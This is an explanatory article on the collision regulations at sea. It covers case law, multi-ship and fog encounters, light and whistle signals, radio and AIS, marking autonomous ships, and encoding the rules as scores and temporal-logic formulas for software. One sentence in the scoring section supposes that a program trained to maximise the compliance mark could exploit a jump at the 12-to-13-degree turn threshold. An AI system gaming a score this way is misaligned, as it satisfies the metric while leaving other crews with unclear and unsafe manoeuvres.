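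It is less clear whether crews will find the duty easy to recognise. An outbound crew now has to judge from a distance whether another ship is waiting or already shaping to enter. Teare suggested that this is the familiar question of whether the ships are crossing with a risk of collision. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, supports the Supreme Court's result but thinks Teare's reading reverses the Court's test. Teare had also worried that an outbound ship that had strayed to the port side of the channel, as the *Ever Smart* had, might receive contradictory orders to hold its course and to go back to starboard. The Supreme Court's answer is that the duty to hold course includes obeying the channel rule, so the ship should go back. Teare observed that this removes the confusion only if mariners bear it in mind.

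The change made only a modest difference to liability. Teare changed the split from 80 per cent on the *Ever Smart* and 20 per cent on the *Alexandra 1*, set at the first trial, to 70 and 30. According to egalegal's summary of *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, the *Ever Smart* could have avoided the consequences of the tanker's failure to give way had it not been for its own "gross" fault in having no lookout, despite the pilot's warning.

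### Three ships at once

Return to the two crossing cargo ships, with A heading north and B heading west. Now add ship C, 6 miles to the north-west of A and heading east at the same 12 knots. All three will reach the same point in 21 minutes. Taking the ships two at a time, the rules give these duties:

| | Duty towards A | Duty towards B | Duty towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship A** | | Give way | Hold course and speed |
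| **Ship B** | Hold course and speed | | Turn to starboard |
| **Ship C** | Give way | Turn to starboard | |

C can meet both its duties with one turn to starboard, but A and B each have two duties that conflict. If A's crew obeys its duty to hold course for C, and B's crew obeys its duty to hold course for A, then A and B collide whatever C does.

The conflict arises because the rules are written for pairs of vessels. In the US Coast Guard's published text, Rules 14 and 15 apply to "two power-driven vessels", and Rule 17 begins with "one of two vessels". None of the three ranks a duty to one ship above a duty to another. Under Rule 8, a turn should not lead to another close-quarters situation, and Rule 2 allows for special circumstances. Both help A's crew choose a sensible manoeuvre, but the crews of B and C cannot use either to predict which duty A will drop.

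The three ships in this example can avoid each other if they all turn 45° to starboard after six minutes. They then circulate like cars on a roundabout, and no two pass within 3 miles of each other. But A and B each have to abandon a duty to hold course, and a crew would want some reason to expect the others to turn too. Less symmetrical encounters may have no such solution.

Salter asked a master mariner what a ferry should do if it is overtaking another ferry and has a third vessel on its port bow. The mariner suggested turning to starboard if there was enough time and room and the turn created no new danger, and otherwise slowing down markedly to let the third vessel pass ahead. If the third vessel was crossing, the overtaking ferry would normally have to keep its speed, so slowing down would mean setting aside that duty to deal with the situation as a whole.

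Both court cases above also involved third ships, though neither was a true conflict of duties. The *Kiveli* had another vessel ahead, the *Cape Natalie*, but Bryan accepted that one bold turn to starboard would have cleared both ships. The *Alexandra 1*'s lawyers argued that an early turn would have brought the tanker too close to a tug and its tow. The assessors replied that a tight turn would have kept it clear of them, and that it could also have stopped or anchored. Crews often have more options than a table of duties suggests, but they have to keep checking every other ship as they manoeuvre.

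### When crews have different information

In fog the crews may not see each other's lights, and one may detect the other on radar without being detected itself. Rule 19 therefore gives neither ship the stand-on role. A crew that detects another ship by radar alone must work out whether a close-quarters situation or a risk of collision is developing and, if so, act in ample time. So far as possible, it must not turn to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship. It must also avoid, so far as possible, turning towards a ship that is abeam or further back. A crew that hears a fog signal apparently ahead of the beam must slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer, and stop if necessary, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

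This protects against a crew that holds course in the belief that an unseen ship will give way, but it also means that neither crew can count on the other to hold course. Suppose A and B meet again, this time in fog and without C. If both turn 45° to starboard after six minutes, they pass 3 miles apart. If both halve their speed instead, the bearing stays steady and they still collide, about 15 minutes later than before. If A turns 45° to starboard and B stops, A heads straight for B. Rule 19 allows each of those actions on its own. The crews would have over twenty minutes to notice the last mistake on radar, which is why Rule 8 requires them to keep checking whether an action is working.

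At the edge of a fog bank, crews may disagree about whether Rule 19 applies. Under Rule 3, ships are in sight of one another only when "one can be observed visually from the other". The rule does not cover the case where ship A's crew can see ship B but B's crew cannot see A. Under British guidance that Salter quotes, a crew that cannot see the other vessel should follow Rule 19. A's crew may then treat the meeting as a crossing and expect B to hold course, while B's crew slows down or turns. A ship with cameras and no lookout would also raise the question of whether a person has to do the observing, which Salter leaves to another forum.

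Even in clear weather, two crews can use different measures of where a ship is going. Its heading is the direction it points, and its course over the ground is the direction it moves. Current and wind make the two differ, especially for slow ships. A ship that points north at 15 knots in a current flowing east at 2 knots moves about 8° east of north. At 5 knots, it moves about 22° east of north.

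Suppose two ships meet bow to bow in that current, one pointing north and the other south, both at 10 knots through the water. Both drift east together, so from either bridge the other ship stays dead ahead with both sidelights showing. An officer who looks out of the window sees a head-on meeting. But their courses over the ground are 011° and 169°, about 23° from opposite, and an officer who relies on those figures could take it for a crossing, in which the northbound ship would hold course and the southbound ship would give way.

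The mistake is fairly harmless here, since the southbound crew would normally turn to starboard either way. But the example shows why it matters how a head-on meeting is identified, which was also disputed in the *Kiveli* appeal. Bryan treated the ships' courses as the basic test and the lights as another way to establish a head-on meeting. The *Kiveli*'s owners argued that the view of the other ship was the only test. Foxton left this undecided too, noting that the rules use both bearing and course over the ground, which are very different ideas. Software that uses satellite positioning and software that uses a camera could disagree in the same way.

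### Words without numbers

Two crews can agree on the category of encounter and on their roles and still expect different things, because the rules use some terms without giving figures for them. Rule 16 requires "early" action, Rule 8 requires ships to pass at a "safe distance", and Rule 2 refers to "the ordinary practice of seamen".

To find out what captains would do in practice, Salter sent a few colleagues a set of scenarios, collated their replies, and sent them back so the group could agree on a plan. Salter concluded that six masters given one scenario can produce seven views. This is an experienced teacher's remark rather than a measurement, as the paper doesn't report how many people replied or how much their answers varied. Salter also reports that mariners disagreed about a table meant to show which rule takes priority, and that when the software ran alongside people, the people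 tended to turn earlier.

The *Alexandra 1* litigation gives figures for one such disagreement, about a single encounter that everyone could study in detail. The two assessors thought the best moment for an early turn was 18 minutes before the collision and the latest was 15. They had considered allowing a turn as late as 10 minutes before, but rejected that because the ships would then pass too close. Teare, the judge, had additional plots of the ships' tracks and settled on about 13. The tanker's lawyers maintained that four or five minutes would have been enough. They were arguing for a client, so the gap of only about two minutes between the assessors' latest time and the judge's is the better guide to honest disagreement.

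The assessors also wanted the ships to pass at least 3 cables apart, which the tanker's lawyers called a counsel of perfection. A turn five minutes before the collision would have left between half a cable and 2 cables between the ships, depending on how the *Ever Smart* manoeuvred.

There is a good case for leaving such words vague. Salter calculates that a 35-metre ferry at 22 knots covers five of its own lengths in about 16 seconds, while a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots takes over two minutes, so no single time limit would suit both. A safe passing distance also depends on where the ships are. The assessors accepted that ships might pass less than a cable apart inside the Jebel Ali channel, where they would be on opposite headings, in communication and probably under experienced pilots, but not in open water outside it. Some crews also cannot measure accurately enough to apply a precise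 figure. *Farwell's* warns that an error of 11.25° in judging a bearing is not unreasonable on some tugs and fishing vessels, so a 3° test for "nearly ahead" would be useless to them.

Sometimes the drafters chose the looser wording on purpose. At the 1972 conference, one draft of Rule 17 would have obliged the stand-on vessel to act as soon as it became apparent that the other vessel was failing to give way. The Netherlands proposed that the stand-on vessel "may" act, and won by 21 votes to 7. Courts have brought that permission close to an obligation, so a crew that reads only the text may expect more freedom than a judge will allow.

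The argument against vague rules is that a crew has to guess when the other ship must act. The assessors thought the *Ever Smart*'s crew should have realised, 11 minutes before the collision, that the *Alexandra 1* was not giving way. From then on, Rule 17 allowed the *Ever Smart* to manoeuvre. But if the *Alexandra 1*'s master had shared the view that the owners' lawyers later took, he would not have thought the tanker's turn was due for another six minutes. During those six minutes, the *Ever Smart*'s crew could have decided that the tanker was breaking the rules and started to take avoiding action, while the tanker's crew still believed they were in good time and expected the *Ever Smart* to hold its course.

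## Manoeuvres and signals that show intention

A crew waiting for another ship to give way cannot see the other officer's decision, only whether the ship has started to turn. Rule 8 therefore covers how avoiding action looks to others as well as what it achieves. In the text published by the US Coast Guard, a change of course or speed must, if circumstances allow, be "large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar". Crews should also avoid a succession of small changes. A turn that takes a ship safely clear can still fall short of this rule if the other crew cannot tell that it has happened.

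### How large a turn has to be

Return to the two crossing ships, with A heading north and obliged to give way, and B heading west and obliged to hold course. Both are doing 12 knots. Suppose A's crew does nothing until the ships are 3 miles apart, a little under 11 minutes before the collision, and then turns to starboard through an angle θ. If the turn is instantaneous, the closest point of approach in nautical miles is:

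*d* = 3 sin(θ/2)

The ships are equally fast, so when one of them turns, the direction of their relative motion changes by only half the angle of the turn.

| A's turn to starboard | Closest approach (nautical miles) | When B's crew sees A's red sidelight |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.26 | After about 9 minutes |
| 30° | 0.78 | After about 4½ minutes |
| 60° | 1.50 | At once |

Before the turn, B is on A's starboard bow, so B's crew sees A's green light. A 45° turn would point A straight at B, so the crew sees the light change from green to red immediately only if A turns further than that. After a smaller turn, the colour changes when B crosses A's bow. With a 10° turn, that happens about a minute before the ships are closest, which is too late to be of much use.

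A's two white masthead lights, the after one higher than the forward one, give B's officer another clue. If they are 100 metres apart, they appear from B 71 metres apart before the turn, 57 after a 10° turn and 26 after a 30° turn. After a 60° turn they again appear 26 metres apart, but the lower light has moved to the other side of the higher one. At 3 miles, the 10° turn shifts the lights relative to each other by about a seventh of a degree, which an officer could easily miss. The 30° turn shifts them by nearly half a degree, roughly the width of the full moon.

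Three miles is also the minimum range at which a large ship's sidelights must be visible. The minimum is 2 miles for vessels between 12 and 50 metres long and 1 mile for smaller ones. At their closing speed, A and B cover the last mile between them in about three and a half minutes.

Slowing down is harder to see than turning. If A halved its speed at 3 miles instead of turning, it would pass 0.95 miles from B, further than with the 30° turn. But A would still be pointing north, so its lights would look the same. B's officer would have to notice that A's bearing had changed by 5° in three minutes, or see the change on radar. A loaded ship also loses speed gradually, so its bearing would change even more slowly than that. Under Rule 8(c), a change of course alone may be the most effective action where there is enough sea room, and one good reason is that other ships can see it more easily.

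Porathe recounts a collision in the English Channel in which neither ship's turn made its purpose clear. The ferry *St. Germain* was sailing from Dunkirk to Dover, and the bulk carrier *Adarte* was heading north-east up the traffic lane. The *Adarte*'s pilot recognised the Dover ferry on radar and assumed it would cross ahead. That would have made the *Adarte* the give-way vessel, so the pilot began a series of small turns to starboard. But the ferry's captain meant to go south-west, outside the lanes, to find a clearer place to cross them, and the ferry was already turning slowly to port. It kept turning and the ships collided, sinking the *St. Germain* and killing several passengers.

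The pilot was wrong about where the ferry was heading over the next few miles, and the small turns made the mistake harder to notice. One bold turn by the *Adarte* might have made the ferry's captain reconsider, and a sharper turn by the ferry would have shown the pilot that it was not crossing ahead.

The rule could prevent small turns by setting a minimum angle. Hannaford and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Ships and the Collision Avoidance Regulations*, asked 223 deck officers which wording of Rule 8(b) would better preserve safety once autonomous ships were at sea. Only 13 wanted the rule to specify at least 15°, and 208 preferred the existing words. The officers rejected this change most firmly of the 18 in the survey. In the example, a 15° turn at 3 miles would leave 0.39 miles between the ships, so a crew could meet the minimum and still pass uncomfortably close.

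### Measuring how quickly a turn reveals its purpose

Roboticists have a formal measure of what Rule 8(b) asks for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, score a movement by how confident an observer would be of its true goal at each moment, and give early moments more weight. For a path ξ that takes time *T* and has the true goal *G*, the score is:

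legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G* | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Both integrals run from 0 to *T*, and the weight *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t* falls steadily to zero. The score is 1 if the observer is certain of the goal from the start. The probability comes from a model of an observer who expects efficient movement, so the more wasteful the path so far is as a way of reaching a goal, the less likely that goal becomes.

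Dragan and colleagues predicted that legibility and predictability could conflict, and their experiments supported this. The same conflict can arise at sea. If ship A's crew wanted to clear ship B by half a mile with the smallest possible turn, about 19° would be enough. A supervisor who knew the plan would expect that turn, but B's officer would learn more, and sooner, from a turn of 60°.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much B's officer can infer from a turn. Suppose that waves and steering make A's heading vary randomly around the steered course, with a standard deviation of 5°, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The officer starts with even odds on whether A is giving way, and compares two explanations of a change in heading: a deliberate turn of the size observed, or a ship still on its old course. For an observed change of *x* degrees, the odds in favour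 of a deliberate turn are e^(*x*²/50) to 1:

| Observed change | Probability that A is giving way |
|---|---|
| 5° | 62% |
| 10° | 88% |
| 20° | 99.97% |
| 30° | All but about 1 in 66 million |

The figures depend entirely on those assumptions, which are for illustration. An officer can also become surer of a small turn by taking several independent readings. Four readings of a 10° turn are as convincing as one of a 20° turn. But the waves have to change between readings, and the distance between the ships shrinks by more than a quarter of a mile every minute.

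The answer also depends on what the officer expects a giving-way ship to do. If crews normally turn about 30°, a 10° change looks more like a wandering heading than a proper turn. Under the same assumptions, the probability that A is giving way is only about 0.25 per cent. By recommending large turns, Rule 8(b) leads crews to expect them, which makes a small turn easy to mistake for no turn.

A series of small turns scores badly for the same reason. Suppose A's crew has six minutes and will end up 30° to starboard of its old course. If the crew makes the whole turn at once, B's officer is almost certain of A's intention from the start, and the legibility score is close to 1. If the crew turns 10° at the start, another 10° after two minutes and the last 10° after four, the score is about 0.44. A plain average over the six minutes would be 0.67, but the legibility score gives more weight to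 the beginning, when the officer was wrong and had the most time to act.

A larger turn is not always clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, wrote an algorithm that makes a robot deliberately depart from the expected path, up to a set limit. In studies with novice users, departures within the limit made the robot's motion more legible, but larger ones confused people and made them less confident about its intention. A similar limit probably applies to ships, though these studies do not give one. If A turned 150°, B's officer would notice, but might suspect a steering failure or a person overboard.

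### Lights and shapes

Ships also carry lights at night and shapes by day that show their type and condition. Two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls mark a vessel not under command. A trawler shows a green light over a white one, and other fishing vessels show red over white. These signals matter because the duties two ships would ordinarily have can reverse if one of them is fishing or disabled.

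A few signals serve as directions to other vessels. A dredger with an obstruction on one side shows two red lights on that side and two green lights on the side where others may pass. A mine-clearance vessel shows three green lights to warn others not to come within 1,000 metres.

Most signals don't show what a ship will do next. Another ship's crew can work out from a trawler's lights that they must keep clear, but not when the trawler will turn at the end of its tow.

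These signals also depend on the crew remembering to change them. A yacht with its sails up and its engine running counts as a power-driven vessel, and by day its crew should hoist a cone with the point down (boats under 12 metres are exempt in US inland waters). If they forget, the officer of a nearby cargo ship sees a sailing yacht and keeps clear, while the yacht's crew follows the rules for power-driven vessels. If those rules require the yacht to give way, both may manoeuvre at once. Crews can also forget to remove a signal. If a fishing crew leaves its fishing lights on after stowing the nets, which Rule 26 forbids, other ships will give it a priority that it no longer has.

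Because there are so few colours, some light patterns have more than one meaning. Two red lights in a vertical line mark a disabled ship, the obstructed side of a dredger, or a trawler whose net has caught on something. To limit confusion, the rules require the trawler's red lights to be lower than its main green and white lights and visible over a shorter distance, so an approaching officer should see the green and white lights first.

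### Whistle signals

The rules include whistle signals for the moment of manoeuvring, but the same blasts mean different things on the high seas and on US inland waters:

| Signal | International rules | US inland rules |
|---|---|---|
| One short blast | The ship is turning to starboard | A proposal to pass with the other ship to port |
| Two short blasts | The ship is turning to port | A proposal to pass with the other ship to starboard |
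| Three short blasts | The engines are running astern | The same |
| At least five short, rapid blasts | Doubt about the other ship's intentions or actions | The same, and also doubt about a proposed manoeuvre |

Under the international rules, one short blast from ship A means that A is turning, and ship B's crew need not reply. On inland waters, when two power-driven ships are meeting or crossing within half a mile of each other, the blast proposes a manoeuvre. If B's crew agrees, it sounds the same signal back. If it doubts that the plan is safe, it sounds the five-blast signal, and both crews take precautions until they agree.

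A crew that uses the wrong system can mislead the other crew. If B's crew replies to A with one blast out of habit from inland waters, A's crew may think B is turning to starboard when B is holding its course.

The international rules do provide for agreement in one situation, when a ship in a narrow channel can overtake only if the ship ahead makes room. The overtaking crew sounds two prolonged blasts, followed by one short blast to pass on the starboard side or two short blasts to pass on the port side. The crew ahead agrees by sounding one prolonged, one short, one prolonged and one short blast. A crew needs an answer when its plan depends on the other ship moving, but a report is enough when its ship can carry out the manoeuvre alone, as A can when it turns behind B.

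Even a large ship's whistle carries only about 2 miles in good conditions, so B's crew would probably not hear A's signal at 3 miles. Crews can choose to add a flash of white light for each blast, and under the international rules the light must be visible for at least 5 miles, but an officer on the other ship has to be looking to see it. Three blasts mean that the engines are running astern, but there is no whistle signal for simply slowing down, which is the hardest movement to read.

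Unlike the other signals, five blasts show that a crew does not understand another vessel's intentions. A crew in doubt has to sound them immediately. If A's crew makes a turn too small to notice, five blasts from B are the first sign that the turn did not make A's intentions clear. A's crew can then make a larger turn.

A's crew cannot tell from the signal whether B's crew failed to see the turn, thinks it was not enough, or has confused A with another ship. The signal also has no effect if nobody responds to it, as Captain Nibbs found with the freighter.

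Software on an autonomous ship would have to recognise these sounds and work out which ship made them. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) questions whether sound and speech recognition will be enough to comply with the rules. According to the literature that Hannaford and colleagues reviewed, sensors can already detect fog signals adequately. But a microphone can pick up five blasts without identifying the ship that the other crew is worried about.

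### Radio agreements

A radio call seems to solve these problems, because two officers can say what they plan to do and confirm that they have understood each other. Under the inland rules, crews that have reached an agreement by radio need not sound the whistle signals. If they fail to agree, they must exchange whistle signals in good time, and those signals prevail.

The inland version of Rule 14 also begins "Unless otherwise agreed", so two crews meeting head-on may arrange to pass starboard to starboard instead of making the usual manoeuvre. On the Great Lakes, the western rivers and some other waters, a power-driven ship heading downstream with the current behind it has the right of way over one heading upstream, and proposes how the two should pass.

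The international version of Rule 14 does not contain the words "unless otherwise agreed", so an agreement between two crews at sea to pass starboard to starboard contradicts the rule. They may pass safely if both have understood the agreement. The danger is that it binds only the people who heard it, while everyone else still expects the ships to follow the rule.

This could go wrong for ships A and B. Suppose B's officer calls "the ship on my port bow" and offers to turn to port and pass behind it. A third ship accepts, and B's officer thinks the reply came from A, whose officer has heard nothing. B turns 45° to port as agreed, and A turns 45° to starboard as the rules require. The ships are now heading straight at each other, and each crew believes it has done the right thing. Without the call, B would have held course and A would have passed astern of it.

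Before the Jebel Ali collision, the *Alexandra 1*'s master made a similar mistake about a vessel's identity after overhearing a radio exchange with a tug, though no agreement was involved. Teare's judgment is good evidence that an overheard conversation can mislead an experienced master, but it doesn't show how often crews reach agreements with the wrong ship or how many collisions radio calls have prevented.

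Radio can still help a crew follow the rules. A's officer might call B by name, give both positions, and say that A is turning to starboard to pass astern. If B's crew misses the call, or another ship answers it, A makes the same turn anyway. But if the call proposes a manoeuvre that departs from the rules, a misunderstanding leaves the two crews following different plans.

An unmanned ship also needs a way to take part in these conversations. MarineLink notes that, in US waters, courts have treated a failure to monitor the radio and answer calls as grounds for liability. Under the IMO's voluntary Code for autonomous ships, a remote control station should be able to monitor the ship's communications and communicate through the ship. An officer on a nearby ship could then be talking to someone many miles away who sees the encounter on a screen.

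### What AIS leaves out

AIS makes it easier to call the right ship by name. Its broadcasts give the ship's current position, course and speed, but not the duty its crew believes it has or the turn it is about to make.

The case of the *St. Germain* shows that identifying a ship correctly doesn't always reveal what its crew intends to do. The *Adarte*'s pilot recognised the ferry and knew its usual route, but guessed wrongly about its next few miles. A modern AIS display might have confirmed that the ship was the *St. Germain* and that it was bound for Dover, but both facts would have supported the same wrong guess.

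AIS coverage is also uneven. Porathe points out that ships under the SOLAS safety convention must transmit on AIS, including passenger ships on international voyages and other ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. Many small craft do not have to. A set can also fail, as the *Alexandra 1*'s had, and crews enter details such as the destination and the ship's status by hand. An officer who relies on AIS alone may miss a small boat or believe that a ship is still anchored after it has left.

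### Sharing routes before the ships meet

Crews could fill part of the gap by broadcasting where they plan to go next. In the route exchange that Porathe supports, each ship sends several upcoming waypoints by AIS to every ship within radio range, and other crews see the planned track on their charts. With this system, the *Adarte*'s pilot would have seen the ferry's route turning to the south-west. Crews already have to plan the whole voyage, so much of the information exists.

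A 2014 simulator study in the ACCSEAS project asked 11 professionals for their opinions on ships showing their intentions. They were British, Swedish and Danish bridge officers, harbour masters, pilots and traffic controllers with experience of busy waters, and the test area was the Humber Estuary in England. Their feedback was positive overall, which suggests that experienced people can see a use for the idea. It is weak evidence about safety, because approval from 11 people does not establish that they avoided more close encounters or misread fewer ships.

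Route exchange probably works best before there is any risk of collision, when both crews are free to change their plans and a crew that sees two routes meeting can adjust early. Porathe presents it as a way to keep ships out of the close-quarters situations in which the collision rules apply.

Once there is a risk of collision, a shared route could cause confusion. Suppose A's published track runs straight across B's bow, and A then turns to starboard to give way. Until somebody updates the track, the route B's officer sees will not match A's movement. The officer might also treat the track as an offer that overrides the rules, causing the same problem as a misunderstood radio agreement. Crews would need to know that a displayed route does not change any ship's duty.

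At its May 2026 session, IMO's safety committee introduced the VHF Data Exchange System, a newer radio system for sharing more data, as an alternative to traditional AIS, according to a summary by ABS, which sets technical standards for ships (*Brief*, 2026). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) includes data sharing over the same system in its proposals for autonomous ships. Introducing the system does not settle what data ships should send or how crews should interpret it.

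### What an autonomous ship should show

Route sharing would help any ship, but the case for it is stronger when software is steering. Porathe argues for "automation transparency", meaning that an autonomous ship's behaviour must make sense to people on other vessels. He proposes that the ship show that it is steering itself, what its sensors have detected, and what it intends to do.

The sensor information is the most unusual of these. Porathe suggests a live chart of every vessel the software has found, which other ships, coastguards and traffic controllers could view online. A fishing crew could look for their own boat on the chart and, if it was missing, know not to expect the autonomous ship to give way. When a human is on watch, the crew can only guess from the approaching ship's behaviour whether anyone aboard has seen them. But the people who most need the chart are often in small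 boats, with no hand free and perhaps no internet connection.

Research on transparency has paid much attention to the people who supervise autonomous ships. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and proposed a system that adapts its explanations to the supervisor's state, to reduce mental workload and help the supervisor take over in time. They recognise that opaque software is also hard for nearby seafarers to predict. But a detailed explanation on a screen ashore does not help an officer two miles from the ship, who needs an early turn of 40° or 50° more than an account of how the software chose it.

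The IMO Code relies on Rule 8(b) of the collision rules, with which the ship should also comply, to require actions that other crews can recognise. The Code's own provisions on avoiding collisions call for timely decisions, an assessment of the risk, and actions that do not create another intolerable danger, but they do not repeat this requirement. A developer who tested only for timeliness and passing distance could therefore overlook it.

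### Whether to mark autonomous ships

The first item on Porathe's list, a sign that software is steering, is the simplest to provide. He suggests an "A" beside the ship's AIS symbol and a purple all-round light on the mast at night, because the collision rules do not use purple for anything else. A proposal in MarineLink goes further, with amendments that would add special lights, shapes and sound signals, and a new AIS designation.

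Deck officers seem to like the idea. In the survey by Hannaford and colleagues, 161 of the 223 officers favoured a light in a colour not already in use, 47 preferred the existing rule and 15 thought the two equally good. No other proposed change had as much support. The researchers recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, and fewer than half of the 562 participants completed the survey, so the result may not represent officers in general.

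In arguing for marking autonomous ships, Porathe reasons that if they always followed the collision rules, other crews could learn how they behave and would have less need to allow for the mistakes and violations they expect from people. But he adds that visibility might be different for an autonomous ship's sensors than for a human eye, so the software could apply the fog rule while a nearby crew applied the rules for ships in sight of each other. A mark would at least warn the crew that this might happen.

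The main objection to marking autonomous ships is that it could change how other crews steer. A crew that thinks software will always yield might delay its own turn, even when it has the duty to give way. A nervous crew might manoeuvre early when it should hold course. Suppose A is autonomous and B's crew distrusts it because of its purple light, so they turn to port. If A's software makes its correct turn to starboard at the same moment, the two ships head for each other and risk a collision.

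Some anecdotes suggest that crews adjust to a recognisable type of ship. An officer on the fast ferry *Stena Carisma* told Porathe that the ferry always kept out of everybody's way because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør had a similar habit in most situations. The collision rules include neither practice and sometimes require a ferry to hold its course. Local crews can come to rely on the habit, while a visiting crew expects the ferry to follow the rules. A mark on autonomous ships might encourage similar unofficial customs.

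The officers' survey cannot settle this because it measured their preferences, not how they would steer. In a better test, crews in a bridge simulator would meet a ship that behaved identically every time but showed its special light in only half the encounters. If the crews turned at different times or passed at different distances when the light was on, the light would be the likely cause.

A signal can identify a vessel without giving it priority. US inland rules already allow vessels on public-safety work, such as firefighting or search and rescue, to show an alternately flashing red and yellow light. Under the rules, this light identifies the vessel but gives it no special privilege, and its crew must not presume that they have right of way. A purple light could work the same way, but crews would have to learn that, unlike the lights of disabled vessels and dredgers, it does not require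 others to keep clear.

The mark would also have to change when control changes. If a person took over from the software during an encounter, B's crew would see the purple light go out, but they could not tell whether a supervisor had stepped in as a precaution or the software had failed. Under the IMO Code, the ship's present control location should be clearly indicated in the remote operations centre and on board. That provision does not extend to other ships, and the Code's navigation chapter mentions no special light or AIS code.

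## Turning the rules into conditions software can check

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and turn far enough to keep well clear, but a program needs numbers for how early and how far. Some engineers supply them by scoring each encounter out of 100. Others write each duty as a logical formula that a ship's track either satisfies or violates.

### Marking an encounter

Many developers have claimed that their software complies with the collision rules but have not defined compliance. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, give the example of a program that ruled out port turns in head-on meetings but did not seem to favour starboard turns large enough for another crew to notice. To measure compliance, they use a program that scores vessels from their position logs. In trials on the water, observers ashore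 ran it live, and it drew a coloured ring around any vessel that came too close to another or scored badly on a rule.

For each encounter, the program measures:

- the angles at which the ships see each other, at first detection and at the closest point of approach
- the distance between them at the closest point
- how far apart they were when the give-way vessel manoeuvred
- how much each ship changed course and speed.

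Woerner and colleagues base the threshold for a readily apparent turn on case law and custom. They report that courts have looked for at least 35°, while common practice often requires at least 30°. They use 30° as the default, citing the standing orders of a US Coast Guard cutter among other evidence. A stand-on vessel loses no marks for changes of up to 2°, which could be ordinary steering error, but loses half the available marks for an unjustified turn of 30°.

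Other numbers have less justification. The evaluator chooses which passing distances count as good, acceptable or a near miss, and how large the deduction for acting late can be.

Suppose ships A and B from the earlier crossing example, in which A must give way, detect each other at 6 miles. A passing distance of 1 mile or more scores 100 for safety, half a mile scores 60 and a quarter of a mile scores 20, with linear interpolation between these points. Acting late deducts up to half the mark, in proportion to how much of the 6-mile gap has closed before A acts. These settings are illustrative, but the deduction for a small turn uses the published defaults.

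| A's turn to starboard | Range when A turns (miles) | Closest approach (miles) | Safety mark | After deduction for delay | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3 | 0.26 | 22 | 16 | 5 |
| 12° | 3 | 0.31 | 30 | 23 | 8 |
| 13° | 3 | 0.34 | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| 30° | 3 | 0.78 | 82 | 62 | 62 |
| 60° | 3 | 1.50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 30° | 6 | 1.55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of this is sensible. A large, early turn gets full marks, and even a 60° turn cannot make up for waiting until 3 miles. But turning 13° instead of 12° more than triples the mark. The published procedure waives the deduction for a small turn if it would be less than 30 per cent, as it is for any turn above 12°. At 12° or below, A also loses marks for not slowing down. The jump is probably an oversight, since Woerner and colleagues want turns of 30°, but a program trained to maximise the mark could exploit it.

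There is also no agreed pass mark, so nobody can yet say whether 62 is a pass. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that Woerner did not define an acceptable score. Woerner and colleagues leave that to the certifying authority.

### Always, eventually and until

A formula does have a pass mark, because it is either true or false of a ship's track. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

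| Operator | True if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | the condition holds at every moment | The ships always stay more than half a mile apart |
| Eventually (F) | the condition holds at one moment or more | The ship eventually turns at least 20° |
| Until (U) | one condition holds until another becomes true | The ship holds its course until the danger is over |

Each operator can have a time limit. F[0, 130] means "at some moment within the next 130 seconds".

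Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use these operators to write the duty to give way in a crossing. With their symbols replaced by words, the formula is:

G( *persistent crossing* ⇒ F[0, *t*react + *t*manoeuvre] *sufficient turn to starboard* **and** F[*t*react, *t*react + 2*t*manoeuvre] *no collision risk* )

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". With a reaction time of 60 seconds and a manoeuvre time of 70 seconds, the ship must complete a sufficient turn within 130 seconds. The collision risk must be gone at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

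Each phrase in the formula has its own definition. A crossing exists if the two ships are on course to pass too close within 420 seconds, the other ship is between 5° and 112.5° to starboard, and it is pointing across to the left. The crossing is persistent if it is just beginning and would last for the whole reaction time with both ships holding course and speed. This requirement keeps the ship from manoeuvring for an encounter that would soon end anyway.

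Krasowski and Althoff set the parameters by hand, and each involves a compromise:

| Parameter | Value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead time | 420 s | The duty to give way begins earlier |
| Reaction time | 60 s | The ship ignores more short-lived encounters, but its deadline for turning is later |
| Manoeuvre time | 70 s | Slower ships can comply, but the other crew may wait longer for a turn |
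| Minimum turn | 20° | The turn is easier to see, but the detour is longer |
| Required clearance | Two lengths of the other ship | The ship must turn further or sooner |
| Head-on limit | 5° | Both ships have to turn in more encounters |
| Emergency look-ahead | 180 s | The emergency rule takes over from the ordinary rules sooner |

For A and B, the look-ahead time matters most. They close at 17 knots, so the formula gives A no duty until they are about 2 miles apart, 420 seconds before the collision. If A then used the full 130 seconds allowed for the turn, the ships would be 1.4 miles apart when it finished. By then, on the ranges suggested in Cockcroft and Lameijer's leading guide to the rules, B might already be free to act for itself. A ship could therefore satisfy the formula and still be late by the guide's standards. Doubling the look-ahead time would start A's duty at about 4 miles.

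The duty to stand on uses "until". A stand-on vessel must not turn by 10° or more until it stops being the stand-on vessel. The emergency rule also uses "until", requiring the ship to carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over. An emergency begins if, at any moment in the next 180 seconds, the ship would be somewhere the other vessel could also be, assuming the ship holds its course and speed. These formulas leave out the middle stage of Rule 17, in which the stand-on vessel *may* act but does not have to.

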